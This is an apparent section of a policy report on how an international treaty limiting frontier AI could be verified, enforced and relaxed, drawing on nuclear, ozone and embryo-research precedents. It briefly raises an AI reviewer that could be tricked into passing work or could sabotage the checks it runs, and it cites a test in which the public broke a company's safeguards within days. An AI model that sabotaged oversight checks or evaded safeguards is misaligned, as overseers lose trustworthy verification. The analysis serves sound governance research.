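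Inspectors might not have caught the programme, since the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. Soviet leaders might also have refused to sign a treaty that included inspections. But without inspections, they could expand a forbidden programme for well over a decade at little risk. Governments negotiated over an inspection protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies are likely to make the same two arguments.

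### What inspectors of AI could do now

Inspectors usually start from a country's declaration of what it has, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could yet write a good one for AI. Countries under IAEA safeguards must keep national accounts of their nuclear material. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year. China's government has more authority over its companies but divides supervision among several ministries and agencies. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the modest US-Chinese channel for AI incidents would require both governments to make their own companies report first.

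Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and described six ways of checking how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. A government could start using the methods that rely on people with little preparation. The technical methods need substantial research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get round them.

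Two other studies broadly agree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips and install cameras, but that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table draws on all three studies.

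| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres | How many chips are there | Ready, but needs many inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Ready, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing is going on | Ready for coarse estimates |
| Timing a chip's replies to distant servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term, if chips are secure enough |
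| Sensors and network devices added to existing chips | Whether declared work matches actual use | Needs research; one version might take under two years |
| Meters built into new chips | Total computation | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 to spread |

If chip makers began work on built-in meters in January 2027, the meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A government that wanted a limit before then would have to rely on cameras, visits and people. *Mechanisms to Verify* stresses that access can often take the place of technology, so a country that dislikes intrusive inspections has a reason to pay for research into that technology.

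Locating chips is among the easier technical tasks. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could locate chips worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. Governments could test such methods before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using them to enforce American export controls, which would be useful in itself and would show how well the methods work.

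Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they were used for. One approach is to account for chip time much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. The owner logs each job, inspectors check a sample by rerunning parts of it, and the owner then shows that too few unaccounted-for hours remain for a forbidden training run. On the MIRI draft's figures, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. A data centre with 10,000 of them has 7.2 million chip-hours a month. A banned run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 280,000 of those, so inspectors could rule it out by accounting for a little over 96% of the time. To rule out an undeclared run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, they would have to account for 99.96%.

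Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so in a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error could hide enough for ten bombs. The agency compensates with cameras, seals and inspectors permanently on site. Inspectors of AI development could take similar steps, but re-running a computing job requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak its details, which *Mechanisms to Verify* calls "a tall order".

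False alarms are another problem. In one set of tests, software identified AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to hide anything. If it wrongly flagged 5% of lawful jobs, a data centre that ran 10,000 of them would produce 500 false alarms. A political council is badly suited to dismissing these quickly without missing a real violation. Technical staff could clear most alarms and send governments only those that the data centre's owner could not explain.

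Imperfect checks can catch more cheating when combined. Suppose each of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe has a 30% chance of exposing a cheating country, independently of the others, and never accuses an innocent one. The three that rely on people would together catch a cheating country 66% of the time, and all six would do so 88% of the time. A government that initially sees a 40% chance that its rival is complying should raise that estimate to 66% if those three methods find nothing, and to 85% if all six find nothing.

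In the earlier two-rival calculation, a government that valued a rival-led world at 0.5 had to be about 46% confident before it would wait, and one that valued it at 0.2 had to be 84% confident. The first government might accept the methods available today, but the second would need all six, and even those would barely be enough. Treating the methods as independent is also generous, because a state that can scare its engineers out of reporting a violation can probably intimidate them in interviews too.

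Baker and colleagues also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 chips. To find smaller hidden clusters, it relies partly on intelligence work, which Scher and colleagues would protect with a clause from Cold War treaties. The clause would let each side watch the other with satellites and other remote means, and would bar both from interfering with that monitoring.

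### Checking limits on research

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including interviews, search warrants, resident auditors, sting operations and signed statements from employees. Several would be familiar to police or corporate compliance offices. He estimates that the people able to advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to know who most of them are. He also guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

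Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence services most to expose secret projects, which is consistent with how the Soviet biological programme was discovered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI inspectorate could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Search warrants would need a judge whom both sides accept. Scher suggests an international judge appointed with the consent of the country to be searched, but that country's government could keep the post empty by withholding consent.

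For companies that have declared themselves, he prefers automated review of their code and what their AI systems are doing. As in the MIRI draft, inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in sizeable training runs on monitored chips. This could stop anyone from using a secretly discovered method in the largest data centres, even if nobody found the people who discovered it.

Scher considers unknown data centres the hardest problem, and it gets harder as AI takes over more of the research. Any scientist working on a secret project might reveal it, but if AI systems can do the work, the project needs mainly chips and electricity. The verification methods that are ready today would then lose much of their value. He is uncertain how well countries could verify research limits at all. The surveillance involved would also threaten liberty, which is a reason to limit it to declared companies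 and cases of specific suspicion.

### Why approving is harder than stopping

An inspector can check that work has stopped by counting chips and reading logs, but approving new work requires someone to understand it. Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within a country, where a company can show its secrets to a regulator that does not compete with it and punishes staff who leak. He doubts that rival governments would trust any international staff with a safety case that described their best methods.

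If a safety case leaked, the country that submitted it for approval would lose part of its lead, and any secret project elsewhere would speed up. Suppose a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power learned from the leak how to do the same training with a third of the computation. On Carlsmith's figures, it would catch up in about 1.2 years instead of 2.2, so a procedure meant to make the next step safe could nearly halve the time available for safety work.

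Neutral staff are the obvious remedy, but neutrality is fragile, as the United Nations' experience in Iraq shows. The commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. The Washington Institute's *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997) records that Iraq announced in October 1997 that it would bar Americans from the teams. Iraq had plenty to hide, but its complaint about spying had some basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The commission's successor hired its own staff.

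The MIRI draft would impose criminal penalties on staff who leaked. This might deter a careless employee, but would do less to deter one whose own government had sent him and would protect him afterwards. Qualified neutral staff are also scarce, since most people who understand frontier AI work for American or Chinese companies. When the IAEA needed to examine actual bomb programmes, it could bring in weapons experts from the nuclear powers, who had little to learn from a beginner's design. No outside expert would have so little to learn from inspecting the world's leading AI company.

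When rivals inspect each other, they don't need to find neutral inspectors, because each side trusts its own. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans could X-ray containers leaving the factory to check for banned missiles. They only had to recognise a missile's shape and size. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

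An inspector who reads a safety case on behalf of a rival government will report its contents to that government. The MIRI draft can use paired inspectors for medium-sized training runs because it allows only methods on an approved list, so the code contains nothing new and there is little to steal. The same restriction prevents the arrangement from approving anything that goes beyond known methods.

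Automated checks could in principle examine secret information and disclose only the result. In the late 1990s American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on devices that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show a green or red light without revealing the weapon's design. No treaty has used them. Some AI chips can already run code that both sides have approved while hiding the data from both. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that this does not yet work across many chips at once, as checking a frontier training run would require. Scher would let an AI reviewer read a company's code and report only violations, but warns that inspectors would have to make sure that nobody could trick the reviewer and that it was not sabotaging the checks. A machine could probably confirm which tests a developer had run and their scores long before anyone trusted it to judge a safety case.

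If countries pooled their knowledge, they would have no secret methods to hide from each other. Carlsmith concedes that this would change little if spies were going to steal the methods anyway. But the leading country would have to give up its lead, and if the agreement later collapsed, it would have helped its rival compete. Sharing the knowledge with more countries would also make it more likely to reach a project outside the agreement. This option makes most sense inside a joint laboratory whose members have already given up their own frontier work.

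The last possibility is to approve nothing. Inspectors would then only need to check that forbidden work was not happening, which makes this the easiest rule to verify and perhaps the right one for the first months of an agreement. Carlsmith objects that safety researchers need to experiment on real systems, and that governments are less likely to accept a halt with no planned way to end it. He also doubts that a halt could last for decades, so a regime that never developed a way to approve work might end with a return to racing.

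The most workable arrangement seems to be for each country's own regulator to read the full safety case, while the rival receives only machine-checked facts: the amount of computation, the tests, the scores and whether the model's weights had stayed secure. The rival wouldn't see the methods, but it would still be relying on a foreign regulator's judgment that the system was safe. The two governments could reduce this reliance by agreeing beforehand which tests count and what scores are good enough. But for work well beyond existing systems, nobody yet has tests good enough to put in such an agreement.

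## Responding to violations and to countries that stay out

When inspectors find a breach of a nuclear treaty, or a government refuses to let them look, the response can go through six steps, from a formal finding to the use of force. The order is loose. Governments can impose their own sanctions at any point, but UN sanctions come only after a referral to the Security Council.

| Step | Who decides | Standard of proof | If the violator has a Security Council veto |
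|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of non-compliance | IAEA board, by majority | The country broke its inspection agreement | No effect, since the board has no vetoes |
| Time to explain | IAEA board | The country has to answer the agency's questions | No effect |
| Loss of benefits | IAEA board; all members vote on suspension | No full correction within a "reasonable time" | No effect on the vote, but a great power needs little help |
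| Sanctions | Each government for itself; the Security Council for all | Each government's own law; for the council, a threat to peace | It can block UN sanctions and retaliate against the others |
| Referral to the Security Council | IAEA board, by majority | A breach, or the agency's inability to rule out diversion | The referral goes ahead, but the violator can block any action |
| Force | Security Council, or a state claiming self-defence | A threat to peace; for self-defence, an armed attack | The council cannot authorise it |

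The International Atomic Energy Agency's board can report a country if the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, so a government can't protect itself by withholding records. An AI body would need a similar rule, because a government that hid a training run would also hide the evidence.

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a government that suspects a violation notifies the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection, and the accused country must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough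 that governments will wait for a ruling before acting alone.

The complaint procedure may be too slow to stop smaller banned training runs. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips could finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips almost four months, so the procedure has a better chance of interrupting the largest projects.

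### Iran

IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at places in Iran that its government had never declared. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the agency's board passed five resolutions demanding cooperation (IAEA, 2025). On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, though it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It did so partly because Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the particles and had not said where nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). According to DW, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of 35 in favour. Iran announced that it would open another enrichment site.

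Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States hit three facilities on 22 June. Neither the IAEA nor the Security Council had authorised the attacks. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, but the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that no country can suspend its inspection agreement. These dates come from an IAEA report of November 2026 that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in full (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026)).

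Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has suggested that the board's finding gave political cover for the attack (Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*). The finding is very unlikely to have caused the attack, because a bombing campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to plan. But a government that expects to be bombed after a finding has less reason to let inspectors gather evidence that could lead to one.

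The UN sanctions on Iran returned through an unusual "snapback" clause, which the Security Council included when it lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal. Any party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so countries friendly to Iran could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

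Russia and China call the return of UN sanctions on Iran legally void. In September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension for the UN experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported it, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). The snapback clause prevented a veto from stopping the sanctions, but continued monitoring still required a new vote.

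Attempts to restart inspections went badly too. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. That November the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A new war began on 28 February 2026. Its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear facilities again.

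The board referred Iran to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, 15 months after its finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China opposed the referral, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only after the fighting had ended and Iran had convincing guarantees against further attacks (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*). As of 19 November, inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

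The strikes had some effect. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). But the agency can no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* estimates that this would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors were due to visit. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that the agency has never inspected the plant and that its exact location is unconfirmed. Nobody can tell whether the attacks reduced the danger until someone accounts for the uranium. Bombing a data centre could leave the same uncertainty, since its owners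 may have copied the model's weights, which are far easier to hide than uranium.

### A trade ban on hold-outs

A country that never joins an agreement can't be found in violation of it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals addressed this problem by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990 and stop selling to them by 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country could avoid these restrictions without joining if it kept to the protocol's limits and reported its data.

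A trade ban like this puts more pressure on outsiders as more countries join. Suppose a country gains 5 by staying out, because it can keep making the chemicals freely, but would lose 20 if the whole world stopped the affected trade with it. It should join once members account for more than a quarter of that trade, and its joining increases the losses for countries still outside. Every UN member had joined by 2009. The ban was not the only reason, since chemical companies had found substitutes and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for them.

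The MIRI draft applies similar pressure through chips. Only members could own or operate, without supervision, AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, and members would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to everyone else. The export restrictions would hurt most countries badly because few companies can make these goods. But a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has, whereas a refrigerator factory needs new chemicals every year. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the future would also be unlikely to give it up to protect its trade.

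### Protective Actions

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions" to stop anyone, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that they are trying, or are about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of its limits. The draft mentions cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

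The article also requires the attacker's action to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker may not seize territory or try to change the regime, and it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action only afterwards, so the attacker judges the evidence before striking.

The argument for using force as a last resort concerns a country that has the chips, can withstand sanctions and wants to go ahead. If nobody will use force to stop it, every member has to worry that its own restraint is pointless. A believable threat of force might never have to be carried out. Scher and colleagues also argue that countries will defend themselves whatever a treaty allows, and that written rules may at least limit the abuse of force.

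Mistaken strikes are a serious danger. Suppose that governments investigate 100 suspicious sites, of which five are building superintelligence. If the evidence looks credible at 90% of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones, it will look credible at between four and five of each. If governments strike all of these sites, slightly more than half of the strikes will hit innocent ones. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that it suspected of helping to make nerve gas, but it never produced convincing proof. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

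Force can also undo verification, as it did in Iran. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. In Iraq, inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. Governments declaring their data centres would know that the list would be as useful to an attacker as to an inspector.

### What the UN Charter allows

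The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept strikes against a danger that might arise later. Article XII claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly. But training an AI is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

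Members could argue that by signing they had consented to strikes on their own territory. Countries that stay out have given no such consent, so the legal case for strikes is weakest against them, yet the draft has few other remedies for dealing with them. The legality of cyberattacks that do no physical damage is less clear, although they may still breach another country's sovereignty.

The attacks on Iran show that international law may do little to restrain a determined government. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the principles of the UN Charter, and the Arms Control Association calls the 2025 strikes illegal. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence. Both are still members of the IAEA, and the United States could have vetoed any Security Council resolution against either.

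### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain great powers without an agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Countries that expected this would have little reason to try. The paper proposes that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

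Carlsmith's two-rival figures show how sabotage could deter a government from rushing. If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting 0.45 to a government that considers a rival-led world as bad as extinction. Suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability q, and that success returns both sides to the shared outcome, worth 0.45, and does a further 0.1 of damage to the government that rushed. Rushing is then worth 0.5 − 0.15q, so waiting is better if q is above one-third, and sabotage could change the decision without being reliable.

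That calculation leaves out retaliation, which between nuclear powers could do far more harm than the sabotage prevented. It also holds only if the rival knows when to act. Under mutual assured destruction, a country can wait until missiles are on their way and still retaliate. A saboteur has to act before the project succeeds, using incomplete intelligence about a technology that improves gradually. It may act too late, or so early that it attacks an ordinary commercial project. Developers can also make sabotage harder by spreading their work across many sites or putting it underground.

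An agreed limit would remove some of this uncertainty, and deterrence would then support a treaty instead of replacing it. A training run above 10^24 FLOP is a clearer warning than a "bid for dominance", and inspectors could show that a suspicious project was harmless before anyone attacked it.

### When the violator is one of the two leading powers

The MIRI draft is weakest at constraining its founding members. The consensus rule also covers challenge inspections and findings of a violation, and the draft does not require an accused member to abstain. The United States or China could therefore undergo a challenge inspection only if it voted for one, and either could block a finding that it had misused Protective Actions.

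An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, had a council of 15 that decided most questions by majority. Eight members could have found either power in violation, but they could not have made it obey, and it might never have signed. A more modest change would be to keep consensus for the rules and bar an accused country from voting on its own case. The UN Charter already requires parties to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, though members have often ignored this requirement.

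The body could also take some steps without a vote. The draft requires its technical staff to give the United States and China all the information they collect, so the other power would see signs of a violation even if the council stayed silent. Its inspectors could then veto the violator's medium-sized training runs. Negotiators could add a version of snapback, under which a country that refused an inspection would lose access to new chips after a few days unless the council voted to restore it, and the innocent power could block that vote. But the rule would work only if the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines applied it, even against an ally.

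Beyond that, the other power would have to bargain. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence prohibited one. The two countries had a joint commission for such complaints, but it could not punish anyone. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the Soviets dealt with the radar, and in 1989, six years after its discovery, they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The unfinished radar posed little danger in the meantime, but a secret AI project could keep improving throughout the talks.

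## Reviewing, loosening and ending the limits

A country can obey a limit and still think it is wrong. Better algorithms may have made it too loose, or safety research may have made it stricter than necessary. Unless the members can change the limit together, a government that disagrees with it can only cheat, leave or put up with it.

Most of the debate is about loosening limits. A relaxation condition, once met, allows members to loosen a limit. But a body also needs a way to tighten limits, because algorithms improve, tests may reveal an unexpected danger, and members may discover that they loosened a limit too soon. Cautious governments will also agree to loosen limits more readily if they know they can reverse the decision.

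Restoring a limit never fully reverses the effects of loosening it, because lowering a threshold does not remove the models that developers trained while it was higher. A mistaken tightening mostly causes delay, and this difference is a reason to require more votes for loosening than for tightening.

### What happens without an agreement

Members will often disagree about whether to keep a limit, and the treaty has to settle what happens then. Under a sunset clause, the limit ends on a set date unless members renew it, so those who want to keep it have to win a new vote. Without an end date, the limit continues until members change it, so those who want to loosen it have to win. In 2024, for example, Russia ended the mandate of the experts who monitored UN sanctions on North Korea by vetoing its renewal. The sanctions themselves had no end date and stayed in force.

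Sunset clauses make an agreement easier to sign, because a government that is unsure about the danger gives up less. But they also let companies prepare for the date the limits end. Limits without an end date avoid that problem but may outlast the reasons for them. A fixed cap on computing power also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, because developers can do more with the same amount of computing.

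### Four tests for a relaxation condition

None of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed by Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sets out what success would look like and ends once countries achieve it. Finke asks what such a condition could be for a cap on training computation that NATO's members and China have signed and would raise in steps. He assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations. He proposes four tests:

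- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only if the risk has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it.
- **Verifiability:** every member can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** governments keep enough freedom to change their minds that they would rather stay than cheat.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

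Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In this ranking, he assumes that governments expect large economic benefits from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then rates seven types of condition.

| Condition | What it means | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The limits end only if every member agrees | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
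| Fixed time limit | The limits expire unless members renew them | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | A member may leave if events threaten its vital interests | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Existing AI systems do not cause serious harm | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global project | Countries set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Safety research and society's defences reach a required level | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
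| Later specification | A new organisation works out the condition after the limits begin | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgment, and several are disputable. He rates the absence of incidents as medium for accuracy, but writes that it is far from clear that a period without incidents under the limits would predict safety without them. His high rating for its verifiability is also generous, because it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. He rates having no condition as medium for precedent in the table but low in the text.

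Progress in preparedness gets the only high rating for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. An expert council could estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove that a system meets a safety requirement, or whether anyone can trick it into producing harmful output. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking one company's safeguards and nobody got through on all ten test cases. Once the public could try, several people did so within five days. A body that had loosened its limits after the private test would have had to reconsider within a week.

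The result also depends heavily on how the tests are ranked. Suppose high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and the four tests have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Progress in preparedness then scores 23, ahead of the absence of incidents at 21 and a fixed time limit at 19. With equal weights, the fixed time limit comes first. A government that doubts the danger will probably care less about accuracy than Finke assumes, so it may well prefer a fixed time limit.

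### Five years, then two more

Finke recommends setting the conditions for loosening the limits after the agreement has begun. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The conditions would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

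The idea comes from the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed themselves to research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to a later protocol. Finke would reverse the order, because AI is developing too fast for research to come first. The limits would apply immediately, and only the conditions for loosening them would be decided later, after the organisation had seen how safety research fares under the limits.

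Deferring the decision is sensible when nobody knows what the condition should be. But it means the recommended option cannot be scored on the test Finke considers most important until the organisation has done its work, which is why the table has no ratings for accuracy and verifiability in that row.

The default is a more serious weakness. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 signatories. If each had a 95% chance of accepting the proposed conditions, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept is only 18%. The real chance would be higher because allies influence one another. But a unanimous vote to extend would face the same difficulty, so the agreement could end because a few governments refused, regardless of how the risk had changed. As a remedy, Finke mentions naming a smaller group of countries whose consent is enough.

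Five years is also a long time to keep the cap fixed. Even if the computation needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to drop below 10^22 before the term ended. The organisation would need the power to adjust the cap throughout the term, separately from the debate over when to lift it.

### How the ozone treaty adjusts its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best-tested procedure for reviewing limits. Its members must reassess their controls at least every four years, using reports from standing panels of experts. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the technology and cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals.

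Any member can then propose an adjustment to the schedule for a chemical already under control. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the members meet. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The original rule instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users more power to block adjustments. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of it. It binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

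The members soon used this procedure. In 1987 they had agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their own deadline to 1996. In 2007 the members moved up the phase-out of HCFCs, a milder group of substitutes, by about a decade. In 2018 they loosened controls slightly, allowing small remaining quantities of HCFCs for a few more uses, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment. They have reached every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote presumably made it harder for one country to hold out.

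The members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals they control. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Adjustments only partly explain this progress. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Some companies also gained from faster deadlines because they had substitutes to sell. An AI company has little to gain from a tighter cap unless the cap hurts a competitor more.

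An AI treaty could use the same division. Changing the number in a compute threshold would be an adjustment, while regulating a new activity, such as the use of existing models, would need an amendment. But with six months' notice before a decision and six months' delay after it, an adjustment would take a year. If algorithms became ten times more efficient in that year, a threshold that was right when proposed would be ten times too loose when it took effect. Either the notice periods would have to be much shorter, or the emergency power in the MIRI draft, which lets the Director-General change thresholds for thirty days, would have to cover the gap.

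The double majority would also work differently in an AI treaty. In the ozone treaty, each group contains many countries, so no single country can block an adjustment. If negotiators put the leading AI powers in one group and that group had only two members, a majority would require both, so each would regain its veto.

### Reopening the 14-day rule

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has no end date and no condition for relaxing it, so it stands until Parliament changes it. In Finke's terms, the limit is highly verifiable, because days are easy to count, but its accuracy is debatable. The Warnock committee chose a point just before the first sign of a body axis, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Many people accept that as a meaningful boundary, but others see it as a convenient place to stop.

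In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the 14-day rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion of the limit. A British research group held a public dialogue in 2023 and found many participants open to a change. The Dutch government's health council recommended 28 days that year. In late 2024 the HFEA decided to recommend the same limit to the British government, but the legal limit in Britain is still 14 days.

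Supporters of the longer limit argue that scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when some birth defects and miscarriages begin. After about 28 days, researchers can study tissue from terminated pregnancies instead. Opponents reply that if legislators extend a limit soon after scientists reach it, the limit only ever described what scientists could do.

Ten years of review without a decision is tolerable for embryo research, because embryos do not become more dangerous while Parliament waits, and the main loss to patients is treatments that might have come sooner. Keeping the rule in place by default also protected it from pressure. A body overseeing AI could follow the same sequence of expert advice, public discussion and a political vote, but it would need a deadline for each stage.

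### When another year of delay is worth it

Any condition for loosening the limits involves a judgment about how much risk to accept. Carlsmith offers a test for idealised cases in which a delay works perfectly and has no side effects. Safe superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, so each year of delay leaves them exposed to those dangers for longer. Under the test, another year of delay is worthwhile if that year's safety work reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than the extra year of exposure adds.

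Let R be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, R′ the chance if they wait a year, and b the yearly background risk that safe AI would remove. Going ahead succeeds with probability 1 − R, and waiting succeeds with probability (1 − b)(1 − R′). Waiting is therefore better when:

R − R′ > b(1 − R′)

When the remaining risk is small, this means simply that the yearly fall in risk must exceed b.

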